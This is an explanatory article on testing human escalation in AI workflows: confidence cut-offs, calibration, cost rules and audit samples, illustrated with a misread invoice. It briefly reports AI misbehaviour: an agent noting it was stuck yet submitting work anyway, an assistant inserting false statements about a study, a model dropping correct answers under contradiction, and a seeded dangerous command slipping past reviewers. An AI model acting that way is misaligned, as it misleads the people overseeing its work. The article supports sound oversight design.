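# Testing when AI workflows hand decisions to people: confidence cut-offs, value triggers and injected test inputs

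## What has to work for a doubtful case to reach a person?

In an automated workflow, escalation means holding a decision that software has made and sending it to a person before it takes effect. Organisations use it where an AI system handles more cases than staff could check one by one, such as supplier invoices, loan applications or social media posts. The system auto-applies most of its outputs, meaning they take effect without human review, and a rule selects the rest for escalation.

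The rule often uses a confidence score, a number that should show how likely an output is to be correct. Outputs that score below a set value, the confidence cut-off, go to a person. An organisation can also use a value trigger, which escalates a case because of what is at stake (money, harm or an irreversible step), whatever the score. For instance, a company might have a clerk check every invoice above $10,000. Hospital laboratories do something similar, called autoverification, with fixed rules about plausible test values. Their ways of testing it carry over to AI systems fairly directly.

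Two AI agents can be about equally accurate and still need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Chatrath and colleagues argue that an agent that is wrong a fifth of the time should be judged by whether anyone can identify those cases and send them to a person.

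### One invoice, six links

A company's AI system might read 1,000 supplier invoices a day and pass the amounts to a payment program. About 30 score below the cut-off, and a clerk reviews those at $4 each. Review then costs about $120 a day, instead of the $4,000 it would cost to check every invoice. The automation rate, the share of cases the system auto-applies, is 97%. Researchers call this coverage.

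The rate depends on what counts as a case. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) reports that software at a Turkish university hospital released 71% of single test results without review but only 21% when counted by tube, presumably because one tube of blood yields several results and any of them may need review. An invoice also has several fields, and the company here counts whole invoices.

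One of today's 30 is a creased scan from a plumber who asked for $1,840, but the system has read the amount as $7,840. That is under $10,000, so the value trigger does not apply. Only the confidence cut-off, which the company has set at 80 out of 100, can send the case to a person before the wrong amount is paid.

The system has to give a low confidence score to the amount it misread. Microsoft's *Invoice capture solution configuration groups* describes a product that scores each field on an invoice from 0 to 100. Suppose the plumber's total scores 62. If it had scored 95, no later step would have stopped the payment.

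Two properties of a score matter here, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely scores match observed accuracy. If scores are well calibrated, about 90% of outputs scored 0.9 are correct. Discrimination is how well scores rank correct outputs above wrong ones. A score can have one property without the other. For example, a system that is right 81% of the time and scores every answer 0.81 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding what to review because they are all the same.

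A score can also be missing. Amazon Augmented AI, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sends doubtful predictions to human reviewers. Its rules for scanned forms, set out in AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Textract*, include a separate condition for a field that the software failed to find. A rule about low scores would miss that field because there is no score to compare.

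**The rule.** Next, software compares 62 with 80. The comparison is simple, but somebody has to configure it correctly. In Microsoft's product, the check for low scores applies only if administrators switch on a setting. They also choose whether an invoice needs manual review for any warning or only for an error. If a low score counts as a warning and only errors require review, the plumber's invoice moves on to the finance system without anyone seeing it.

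Rules with several conditions can also let doubtful cases through. One AWS sample rule sends a form to a person when the score for the employee's name is below 60 and the scores for the individual words are below 85. Under that rule, a form with a name that scores 55 and words that score 90 would not go to a person.

**The router**, the software that sends a case one way or the other, has to stop the payment. If it sends the clerk a copy while the original goes through, the clerk is reviewing an invoice that the company has already paid. Somebody might also scan the plumber's invoice again and get the same wrong amount with a score of 84, which would let it through. Çinpolat's laboratory closed this gap. Once the software has held a test result, any repeat of that test also goes to a specialist, whatever the repeat shows.

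Much depends on what happens to a case by default. ServiceNow's *How Accounts Payable Operations integration with Document Intelligence works* describes a path in which a high-scoring invoice goes forward automatically if its required fields are filled in. For a low-scoring one, the system creates no invoice record until a specialist has opened the case and entered the values. If such a case gets lost, the plumber isn't paid and will probably call about it. In a design where every invoice is due for payment unless something stops it, a lost case leads to a payment of $7,840. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a more cautious design, in which the agent only prepares drafts and a person must approve each one before it posts. With that design, the company here would have to make 1,000 approvals a day instead of its current 30 reviews.

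The queue has to get the held invoice to a clerk who is at work, has the authority to change it, and sees it before the payment date. In Amazon Augmented AI, a review can end as Completed, Failed or Stopped. According to AWS's *Use Amazon CloudWatch Events in Amazon Augmented AI*, the service sends an event for each outcome, and the customer sets up whatever receives and acts on it. If the customer's program treats every ended review as an approval, it will release the machine's reading of the invoice even when the review failed.

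**The person.** The clerk now has to compare the scan with the number on the screen and notice that the 7 should be a 1. If the clerk approves out of habit, the plumber still gets $7,840, and the payment now has a human approval on file. The share of escalated cases that are still wrong after review is the residual reviewer error. Some models of escalation leave it out. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) works out how to divide cases between automatic acceptance, automatic rejection and review. It assumes that reviewers are perfect, so every remaining error in its formulas comes from an automatic decision. This assumption keeps the mathematics manageable but makes the results a best case.

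Finally, the clerk's $1,840 has to replace the machine's $7,840 in the payment record. According to AWS, Amazon Augmented AI saves the model's predictions and the reviewer's answers in one file. Another program must then open that file and use the reviewer's answer. If it reads the wrong field, the company pays the machine's amount even though the clerk corrected it.

All six links have to work for the same invoice. If each worked for 99% of doubtful invoices, independently of the others, all six would work for about 94% of them (0.99 to the sixth power), and nearly two of the day's 30 would not reach a person. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a single failure can affect every doubtful invoice. If somebody switches off the comparison with the cut-off, none of the 30 will reach a person.

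The company might not notice either. A silent failure is a break in the escalation path that raises no alarm, so only a test or an audit reveals it. If the comparison stops working, invoices go out on time, the clerk's queue is empty, and the review bill falls from $120 a day to nothing, so on a monthly report the AI appears to have improved.

### Two opposite mistakes

Even when every part of the path works, some cases are handled wrongly, because the cut-off sorts them by score and some scores are misleading. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a study of online content moderation, describes four possible outcomes. Trusting a correct output does no harm, but trusting a wrong one lets the error through. Escalating takes a reviewer's time whether the output is right or wrong, and helps only when it is wrong, by giving a person the chance to catch the error. In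 the invoice example, a needless review costs $4, while applying the plumber's invoice automatically leads to a $6,000 overpayment, at least until somebody gets the money back.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) observe in *Act or Escalate?* that an agent which doesn't escalate when it is wrong spreads its errors at scale, while one which always escalates never reduces anybody's workload. Either mistake is easy to avoid alone, but avoiding both is hard because the scores of correct and wrong outputs overlap. A higher cut-off catches more wrong outputs but also escalates more correct ones.

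Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, give figures that show the size of the effect. They had a small language model answer 10,705 questions, of which it got 81% right, and trained a separate scorer to predict which answers were correct. Then they looked for cut-offs that would keep the released error rate, the share of auto-applied outputs that are wrong, at or below a target. Worked out per 1,000 answers from their percentages, the results are roughly these:

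| Target for the released error rate | Answers auto-applied | Wrong answers auto-applied | Correct answers escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 855 | 86 | 40 |
| 5% | 621 | 31 | 215 |
| 3% | 382 | 11 | 435 |

Going from 10% to 3% stops 75 more wrong answers from taking effect, but it also sends reviewers nearly 400 more correct answers. These numbers come from one small model and mostly from one kind of question, where the answer is in a given passage. I expect the same trade-off to hold much more widely, since it follows from the overlap.

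Reducing both mistakes together takes a better score. At the 5% target, the best scorer that used only the text of the question and answer could auto-apply 22.7% of answers, against 62.1% for the scorer that used the model's internal state. A limit can also be in the wrong place. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, found that their Beijing hospital laboratory had set the limits for three thyroid measurements too tight, so the software held results unnecessarily. After they adjusted the limits, the share of samples released automatically rose from 75.2% to 77.8%. In their follow-up, they measured that share and the time to a result, but not whether more wrong results were released.

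### Testing the path, the reviewer and the released cases

"Testing the human in the loop" involves at least three jobs, though people often speak of it as one. An organisation can do well on one while failing another.

An injected input is a test case with a known correct routing, fed in at the start of the workflow to see where it goes. The company could create an invoice with a smudged total, submit it by the usual route and check that it reaches the clerk. Gao and colleagues built 503 simulated patients for this kind of test. The software released 196 of them and held 307, each with the alert that the rules required. Çinpolat placed simulated results inside, outside and exactly at each threshold. The cases at the threshold matter because the rules "below 80" and "80 or below" differ only for invoices that score exactly 80.

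Injecting test inputs is unrelated to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions to a language model in the text it processes.

A seeded error is a known wrong output placed before a reviewer to see whether the reviewer catches it. Airports test baggage screeners this way by projecting stored images of threat items onto X-ray images of real bags. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the AI company Anthropic swapped one routine permission request for a dangerous command, and human review caught only 13.6% of the commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A seeded error does not test whether the router would have sent the wrong output to the reviewer, because the test puts it directly on the reviewer's screen.

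An audit sample is a random set of auto-applied cases that a person checks afterwards so that the organisation can estimate its released error rate. Gao and colleagues rechecked 151 of 4,540 results that their software had passed and found none that it should have held, though the true rate of such errors could still be one or two in a hundred. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people routinely review some high-confidence answers, partly to notice when a model's accuracy drifts. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* lists both random samples and low-confidence predictions as things to send to reviewers, though AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026.

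Auditing a 5% sample of the company's 970 auto-applied invoices would mean about 49 reviews a day, costing about $194, which is more than the company spends on escalation. The audit would also come too late to stop a wrong payment, because the money has already gone out.

The plumber's invoice shows why the company needs more than one of these checks. If the system had scored the misread total at 95, the path would have worked as designed and the clerk would never have seen the invoice, so only an audit sample could have caught the error. The company needs seeded errors to detect a clerk who approves everything. If the clerk's correction never reaches the payment record, an audit of auto-applied invoices will miss the failure because the log lists this invoice as reviewed. An injected input would reveal the failure, provided that somebody follows it past the clerk and checks the amount the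 payment program was about to send.

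## Can a confidence score show which outputs are wrong?

A good confidence score puts most wrong outputs below the cut-off, but some wrong outputs score as high as the best correct ones, so no cut-off can separate them. The number of wrong outputs that get through depends largely on how the software produces the score.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Alves and Vermeersch point out that none of these numbers is the probability that the whole answer is correct. An organisation therefore has to derive a confidence score from them or get one some other way.

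### Where scores come from

The method that needs the least computation averages the token probabilities. Alves and Vermeersch use the geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities of an answer's N tokens and takes the Nth root. If a model reads the plumber's total as three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.324 and the score is its cube root, 0.69. When they included the explanation and formatting around each answer, which made up four-fifths of the tokens, the score became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Developers also need access to the probabilities, which companies that sell closed models often restrict, according to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

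Stated confidence needs no such access. The prompt tells the model to add a confidence score to its answer, so the method works with any model and costs almost nothing. But the score is itself generated text, and the wording of the prompt can influence it.

Developers can also make a second call, to the same model or a different one, to ask how likely the first answer is to be correct. This method, which researchers call "LLM-as-judge", also works with closed models but adds one call per case. A newer variant uses a small model built for such decisions, which returns a probability without writing text.

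Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. Suppose the company's system reads the plumber's scan five times. If it gets $7,840 three times and $1,840 twice, the score is 0.6 and the invoice goes to the clerk. If the crease causes the same misreading all five times, the score is 1.0. This method needs only the model's outputs, so it works with closed models, but five readings cost about five times as much as one. Alves and Vermeersch left it out of their comparison because of that cost.

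The last approach trains a separate classifier on past outputs that a person or program has graded right or wrong. One version uses the model's internal state, which in Alves and Vermeersch's study is the list of 2,304 numbers in the model's last layer after it has processed the question and its own answer. The classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a probability. This version can't be used with closed models because their internals can't be inspected. The other version uses only the text of the source passage, the question and the answer, so it works with any model.

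### Why a well-calibrated score can be useless

If a perfectly calibrated score is 0.81 for every answer, as in the earlier example, a cut-off of 0.80 would auto-apply them all and a cut-off of 0.82 would escalate them all, and no cut-off would escalate only some of them.

Suppose another score gives 0.95 to 621 of every 1,000 answers and 0.57 to the other 379, and each number matches its group's accuracy. This score is equally well calibrated, but it also discriminates. A company could auto-apply the 621 and send the rest to reviewers, who would find an error in about four of every ten.

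A badly calibrated score can still show which outputs are wrong. If it gives 0.30 to every correct answer and 0.20 to every wrong one, a cut-off of 0.25 would catch every error.

A common measure, the Brier score, mixes the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

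Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To compute calibration error and resolution, researchers first group answers with similar scores. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's score and its accuracy. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it measures discrimination. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, which is the same for every scoring method applied to the same answers. The constant score has zero calibration error and zero resolution.

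In Alves and Vermeersch's results, the model's stated confidence came close to that, with a calibration error of 0.006 and a resolution of 0.012. The classifier that read the internal state had a much larger calibration error, 0.07, but the highest resolution of any method, 0.064. The two had nearly the same Brier score, and neither did clearly better than the constant score. A buyer who compared only calibration would have picked the stated confidence, which was useless for routing.

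Poor calibration is also much easier to fix. Platt scaling, a standard correction, converts each score to log-odds, multiplies by one constant, adds another, and converts the result back. Developers choose the two constants so that the new scores match the accuracy of graded answers. For the internal-state classifier, this cut the average gap between score and accuracy from 0.22 to 0.006. But the corrected scores rank the answers in the same order, so the correction can't improve discrimination.

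### Eight scores on the same answers

The small model in Alves and Vermeersch's study was the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 2. They trained their classifiers on about 75,000 of its graded answers and compared eight scoring methods on 10,705 others. Of those, 10,541 came from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about given passages, and 164 from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. A program graded every answer against reference answers.

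The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, a measure called ROC-AUC. Random scores would get 0.5, and scores that perfectly separate correct answers from wrong ones would get 1. The last two columns show the automation rate when 95% of auto-applied answers must be correct.

| Score | Works with closed models? | ROC-AUC | Automation rate at 95% accuracy | Same, on six new datasets |
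|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on internal state | No | 0.88 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Classifiers on text (three versions) | Yes | 0.80 | 9.0–22.7% | 0.3–0.4% |
| Token probabilities | Only if the provider returns them | 0.80 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Small decision model | Yes | 0.74 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model as judge | Yes | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Stated confidence | Yes | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A modest difference in ROC-AUC, 0.88 against 0.80, came with a very large difference in automation rate. ROC-AUC averages over the whole range of scores, whereas a strict accuracy target depends only on the highest-scoring answers. The weaker methods gave the highest scores to too many wrong answers.

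Another problem with stated confidence was that it took only 8 distinct values across all 10,705 answers. The judge's score took only 13. This leaves few places to put a cut-off, and moving the cut-off past one value changes whether every answer with that value is accepted or handed to a person. A cut-off of 0.5 on stated confidence would have let nearly every answer through.

The researchers had chosen the cut-offs on the same answers they used for the evaluation, which could have made the results look too good. To check, they chose each cut-off on nine-tenths of the answers and tested it on the remaining tenth. The internal-state classifier still met every target, but one of the text classifiers had a released error rate of 5.8% with a cut-off meant to hold it to 3%.

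These results may not carry over to a current frontier model reading invoices. The judge and the stated confidence came from a very small model, and a larger one might assess its answers better. SQuAD supplied 98.5% of the test questions. On the TruthfulQA questions, the judge scored 0.66 and the internal-state classifier 0.62. With only 164 of these questions, that difference could be due to chance. Both researchers work for Egen AI, a consulting company that sells AI services and paid for the study, and their code isn't public.

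The drop on new data matters most for anyone who wants to use the method. On the six other datasets, the best automation rate fell to a third of its earlier value, even though these were also question-answering tasks with a passage to read. Even that rate depends on someone having graded enough of the new answers to choose a new cut-off. The classifier on internal state still ranked first on all six datasets, so the ranking of the methods seems more reliable than any of the percentages.

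*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports the same weakness in the stated confidence of other small models. Models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. How evenly a model spread its token probabilities was a much better guide to whether it was right.

### How well frontier models state their confidence

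Larger models do better, though unevenly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions were deliberately unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stated a confidence either close to 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers.

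Those questions were puzzles meant to expose overconfidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, used 41 questions that were closer to office work, about a made-up set of credit memos, committee minutes and company reports. Six models answered each question three times. In one condition they got only the documents that held the answer, and in the other they had to search the full folder.

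Sánchez's figures make it possible to work out what a cut-off of 90 out of 100 would have done for two of the models:

| Model and documents | Escalated | Wrong among escalated | Auto-applied | Wrong among auto-applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, relevant documents only | 26 | 8 | 97 | 5 |
| Fable 5, full folder | 37 | 14 | 81 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, relevant documents only | 0 | 0 | 123 | 21 |
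| GPT-5.6-sol, full folder | 5 | 4 | 118 | 22 |

A confidence cut-off helps catch errors by Anthropic's Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave a score of at least 90 for every answer in the easier condition, so the same cut-off would have escalated none of them and missed all 21 errors. The table leaves out four Fable 5 answers from the full folder because they had no usable score. All four were wrong, which is a good reason to escalate any case without one.

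The error counts are probably somewhat too high, because Sánchez found that the grading program sometimes rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Across all six models searching the full folder, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more, and a provisional regrading lowered that to about 50%. The sample is also small. Even at the lower figure, about half of the errors would pass a cut-off of 80.

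Asking a model whether it is sure doesn't reliably show whether its answer is wrong either. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all tended to state higher confidence when they were right. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 very often changed its answer when the tester flatly contradicted it. If a model abandons correct answers when challenged, a changed answer is weak evidence that the first one was wrong.

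### When the agent decides whether to ask

Some workflows have no confidence score. Instead, the agent has a tool for contacting a person and decides when to use it. Models differ widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing information, running 100 sessions for each model. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

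It is harder to measure whether agents ask about the right things. To build *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. An agent can question a simulated colleague, which supplies a missing fact only if asked about it. The researchers checked that agents could almost never solve the tasks without asking.

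They also score the agent's questions, because an agent could find every gap by asking about everything. Their measure combines the share of gaps the agent asks about with the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores 14.5%.

In results from April 2026, four leading models solved between 67% and 91% of the tasks when they had all the information, depending on the model and the type of task. When they had to ask for missing information, none solved as many as 40%. OpenAI's models seldom detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 detected it more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway.

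Newer models do far better. In early December, Muse Wonder led the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with about 80%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77%. Claude Opus 4.6 had 38% and GPT-5.4 had 10%. These figures appear to be the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. Some of the remaining failures are probably unrelated to asking for missing facts, since the April models also failed some tasks when they had every fact.

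Most agents on the leaderboard ran in the same test software, with instructions saying that a knowledgeable person was available. Commercial products come with their own software and instructions, which can change the result a great deal. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's Codex on these tasks with its standard settings, and it solved 7%. With forceful instructions to ask, it solved 53%. Anthropic's Claude Code improved from 3% to 15% at best. Those tests date from May and used older models, but they suggest that an organisation should test the product it will run rather than rely on a score for the underlying model.

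DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied how models hand over finished decisions, which is a little different from asking for a missing fact. They had eight models make predictions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and told each model how accurate predictions of that type usually are. The model then either applied its prediction or escalated it. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so when it was about 91%. So at 80% accuracy, GPT-5-mini would usually go ahead and GPT-5-nano would usually escalate, although both come from the same company and the same generation.

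Telling the models what mistakes cost helped, mostly when they also reasoned more. When the prompt said that a wrong answer costs four times as much as an escalation and GPT-5-mini had more room to reason, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. The researchers also trained a small model to do the cost calculation explicitly. It chose correctly almost every time when the prompt supplied the accuracy figure. Without that figure, it made one up, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%. So models can learn the escalation rule fairly easily, but they still need a reliable estimate of how likely they are to be right.

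### Confident errors

A confident error is a wrong output that scores above the cut-off. Raising the cut-off removes some of these errors, but it can't remove one with the highest possible score.

Many confident errors arise because the same mistake affects both the answer and the score. If a model misreads a digit, it may give the wrong digit a high token probability, state high confidence in it, and read it the same way on a second attempt. Checking with a different company's model helps less than one might hope. In the full folder, four or more of Sánchez's six models failed on 47% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. The provisional regrading lowers that to 14%, so the size of the overlap is quite uncertain, but the models tended to fail on the same questions under both gradings.

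A score can also be accurate for a narrower question than the one that matters. Suppose the plumber sends the same invoice twice and the system reads $1,840 correctly both times. Both readings deserve a high score, but the company should pay only one of them, and a confidence score for the amount would not flag the duplicate. *日常生活成AI最大考驗？* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes ShellBench, a test of AI agents on everyday tasks in cluttered folders of emails, receipts and spreadsheets. In one group of tasks, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect invoice payments up to 40.3% of the time.

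Long outputs add another difficulty because one score covers many statements. While preparing the paper, Sánchez used Fable 5 as an assistant, and it produced accurate tables of results and three false statements about how the study worked, all in the same tone. This is a single incident, but it suggests scoring each field or claim separately where the software allows it.

None of these errors enters the review queue, so finding them is a job for audit samples.

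### When the inputs or the model change

A cut-off that works now may fail later even if nobody changes it. When Alves and Vermeersch tested their internal-state classifier on the six new datasets with the cut-off still at 0.5, the accuracy of the auto-applied answers fell from 95% to 88%, more than doubling their error rate. This was partly because the new questions were harder. The model answered 65% of them correctly, compared with 81% of the earlier ones. The scores had also become somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

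Raising the cut-off doesn't always help after such a change. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026), a higher cut-off never lowers the accuracy of the auto-applied cases, provided that no band of scores is more accurate than all the cases above it taken together. If cases scored 70 to 80 are right more often than those scored above 80, raising the cut-off from 70 to 80 removes the more accurate group from the auto-applied cases.

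Doku tested this condition on film recommendations, online shopping data and hospital records. It mostly held when the uncertainty came from a lack of data, for instance about a new user. It failed when people's tastes changed over time. In that case, a score based on the number of past ratings violated the condition as often as random selection did, presumably because even many old ratings are little help in predicting new tastes. Scores that used recent behaviour, or disagreement among several models, did better but didn't fully fix the problem. None of these systems was a language model, but an invoice reader could easily have the same problem if a large supplier switched to a layout that looks familiar but puts the total somewhere else.

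Replacing the model can be just as disruptive. A classifier that reads internal states is trained for one model, so developers have to retrain it for the next. A new model can also state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, but a given number may not mean what it did for the old model. Newer models aren't reliably better in this respect either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse on ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test than Google's previous generation.

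By Sánchez's figures, a company that used Fable 5 with a cut-off of 90 would have escalated 26 of 123 answers, and 5 wrong answers would have taken effect. If it had then switched to GPT-5.6-sol, it would have escalated none, and 21 wrong answers would have taken effect. Nothing in the escalation path would have broken, and the automation rate would have reached 100%.

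## Where should the confidence cut-off be set?

If a confidence score is a well-calibrated probability, an organisation can calculate the best cut-off from the cost of an error and the cost of a review. Few scores are that well calibrated, so the organisation usually also has to grade a sample of outputs to find out how many errors a cut-off lets through.

### The cost rule

Take an output that is correct with probability p. If an error costs L, auto-applying the output costs (1 − p)L on average. Sending it to a person costs c for the review, plus rL for the errors that remain afterwards, where r is the residual reviewer error. Review is cheaper when

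(1 − p)L > c + rL

Dividing by L and rearranging gives the cut-off:

p < 1 − c/L − r

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the same condition for single fields on financial documents.

In the invoice example, c is $4. Suppose a wrong amount costs the company $200 on average, because most errors are small and suppliers refund many of the large ones. Suppose also that 0.5% of the invoices the clerk reviews are still wrong afterwards. The cut-off is then 1 − 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.975. At that probability, accepting the amount and sending it for review both cost $5 on average. Accepting it carries a 2.5% chance of losing $200, while review costs $4 plus a 0.5% chance of losing $200. The company's present cut-off of 80 out of 100 would be right only if an error cost about $20.50 on average.

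The best cut-off depends heavily on L, the cost of an error. If an error cost $2,000, the cut-off would be 0.993. If it cost only $3, a $4 review would never be worth it, however doubtful the output. This is one reason to have separate rules for large amounts.

However large L gets, the cut-off never rises above 0.995, because the formula treats r as the same for every case. This implies that reviewing an invoice with a 99.8% chance of being right would make it worse on average, which is possible if the clerk sometimes changes correct amounts. A different formula fits better if the clerk catches a share k of the errors and never spoils a correct amount. Review is then worthwhile when p < 1 − c/(kL). A clerk who catches 80% of the errors again gives a cut-off of 0.975, and one who catches half gives 0.96. The cut-off falls as reviewers get worse because each review prevents fewer errors.

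If reviewers make no mistakes, r is 0 and the cut-off is 1 − c/L. This is Chow's rule, from the pattern recognition paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). With a perfect clerk, the invoice cut-off would be 0.98.

Chow's rule also shows how the cost of an error must compare with the cost of a review for a given cut-off to make sense. A cut-off of 0.8 makes sense if an error costs 5 times as much as a review, and 0.9 if it costs 10 times as much. In the invoice example, an error costs 50 times as much. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) explains that some tests of language models use the same relation. A correct answer earns one point and declining to answer earns none. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering is worthwhile only if the model is at least 90% likely to be right.

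The probability only has to be accurate enough to put each case on the correct side of the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a cut-off of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true value is 0.88 or 0.96. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cut-off for each category the software can assign. If the scores for scanned invoices run too high, the invoice company could similarly set separate cut-offs for scanned and electronic invoices.

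### Limiting the released error rate instead

Many organisations can't put a figure on the harm an error causes. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that this is hard when errors and reviews are measured in different units, such as harm to a patient and minutes of a nurse's time. The usual alternative is to limit the released error rate and automate as much as possible within that limit. Alves and Vermeersch suggest a strict target for errors that are hard to reverse, such as a wrong entry in a patient record, and a looser one for errors like a mislabelled support ticket.

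A limit of this kind applies to the average error rate across everything the system auto-applies, whereas the cost rule applies to each case. A system can therefore meet the limit while auto-applying cases that would be cheaper to review. Suppose that in one day the invoice company auto-applies 900 invoices that are each 99% likely to be right and 50 that are each 40% likely to be right. It should expect 39 errors in 950 invoices, or 4.1%, which is within a 5% limit. But 30 of those errors would come from the 50 doubtful invoices and would cost $6,000. Reviewing the 50 would cost about $250, including the cost of errors the clerk would miss.

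Doku's hospital data show how quickly the automation rate can fall as the accuracy target rises. The software assigned 10,000 hospital stays to 12 care pathways to decide which requests for advance approval of treatment could skip manual review. Its score combined how far the best pathway was ahead of the next with how much of the relevant evidence the record contained. The last column below is calculated from Doku's percentages.

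| Cut-off | Automation rate | Accuracy of auto-applied cases | Wrong cases auto-applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% | 6,520 |
| 0.2 | 84% | 38.7% | about 5,150 |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% | about 820 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% | about 110 |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% | about 20 |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% | about 1 |

The software was right only about a third of the time overall, so a strict cut-off left very few cases to automate. Doku suggests that automating even 3% of cases could be useful at scale, since a system with 100,000 cases a month would handle 3,000 of them without review.

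The average error rate can mislead because it can hide a higher error rate among the cases added by lowering the cut-off. In the table, lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 adds roughly 500 auto-applied cases, of which about 90 are wrong. That is 18% of the added cases, compared with a released error rate of 14% at 0.6. Someone deciding whether to lower the cut-off should weigh the 90 additional errors against the 500 reviews avoided.

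### Two cut-offs

For a yes-or-no decision where the score is the probability of yes, an organisation can use two cut-offs. The software accepts cases above the upper cut-off, rejects cases below the lower one, and sends those in between to a person. Muric and Minton study this design, with examples such as deciding whether two database records describe the same thing.

For instance, the invoice company could have software estimate the probability that an invoice duplicates an earlier one. Suppose paying a duplicate costs $200, refusing a genuine invoice costs $40 in late fees and phone calls, and a clerk who makes no mistakes costs $4 per review. Paying without review is cheapest when the probability of a duplicate is below 4/200, or 0.02. Refusing without review is cheapest when it is above 1 − 4/40, or 0.90. Paying without review requires more certainty (98%) than refusing without review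 (90%) because paying a duplicate costs five times as much as refusing a genuine invoice.

If both kinds of error cost the same amount, L, and a review costs c, the cut-offs are c/L and 1 − c/L. They meet at 0.5 when a review costs half as much as an error. If a review costs more than that, it is never worthwhile, because even a coin toss would be right half the time and so cost less on average.

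An automatic refusal takes effect without review just as an automatic payment does, so audits of the released error rate should cover both.

### When there are too few reviewers

A cut-off of 0.975 might send 200 invoices a day to a clerk who has time for 60. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) addresses this situation, where nobody knows exactly what it costs to hold a case for review, but staff can review only a limited number. If all errors cost about the same, the clerk should get the 60 invoices with the lowest confidence scores, so the cut-off is set at the sixtieth-lowest score.

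If that invoice scores 0.90, reviewing one more like it would save $19 in expected errors and cost $4. The company could consider that $15 difference when deciding whether to hire another clerk. Unlike a fixed cut-off, a fixed daily quota lets more doubtful invoices go out unchecked on days with many bad scans, because the sixtieth invoice then has a lower score.

Reviewers can find more errors in the same number of reviews when the confidence score is better. In Alves and Vermeersch's study, 19% of all answers were wrong, and each method had to keep auto-applied answers 95% correct. With the classifier that read the model's internal state, 43% of the answers in the review queue were wrong, compared with 24% for the best text classifier.

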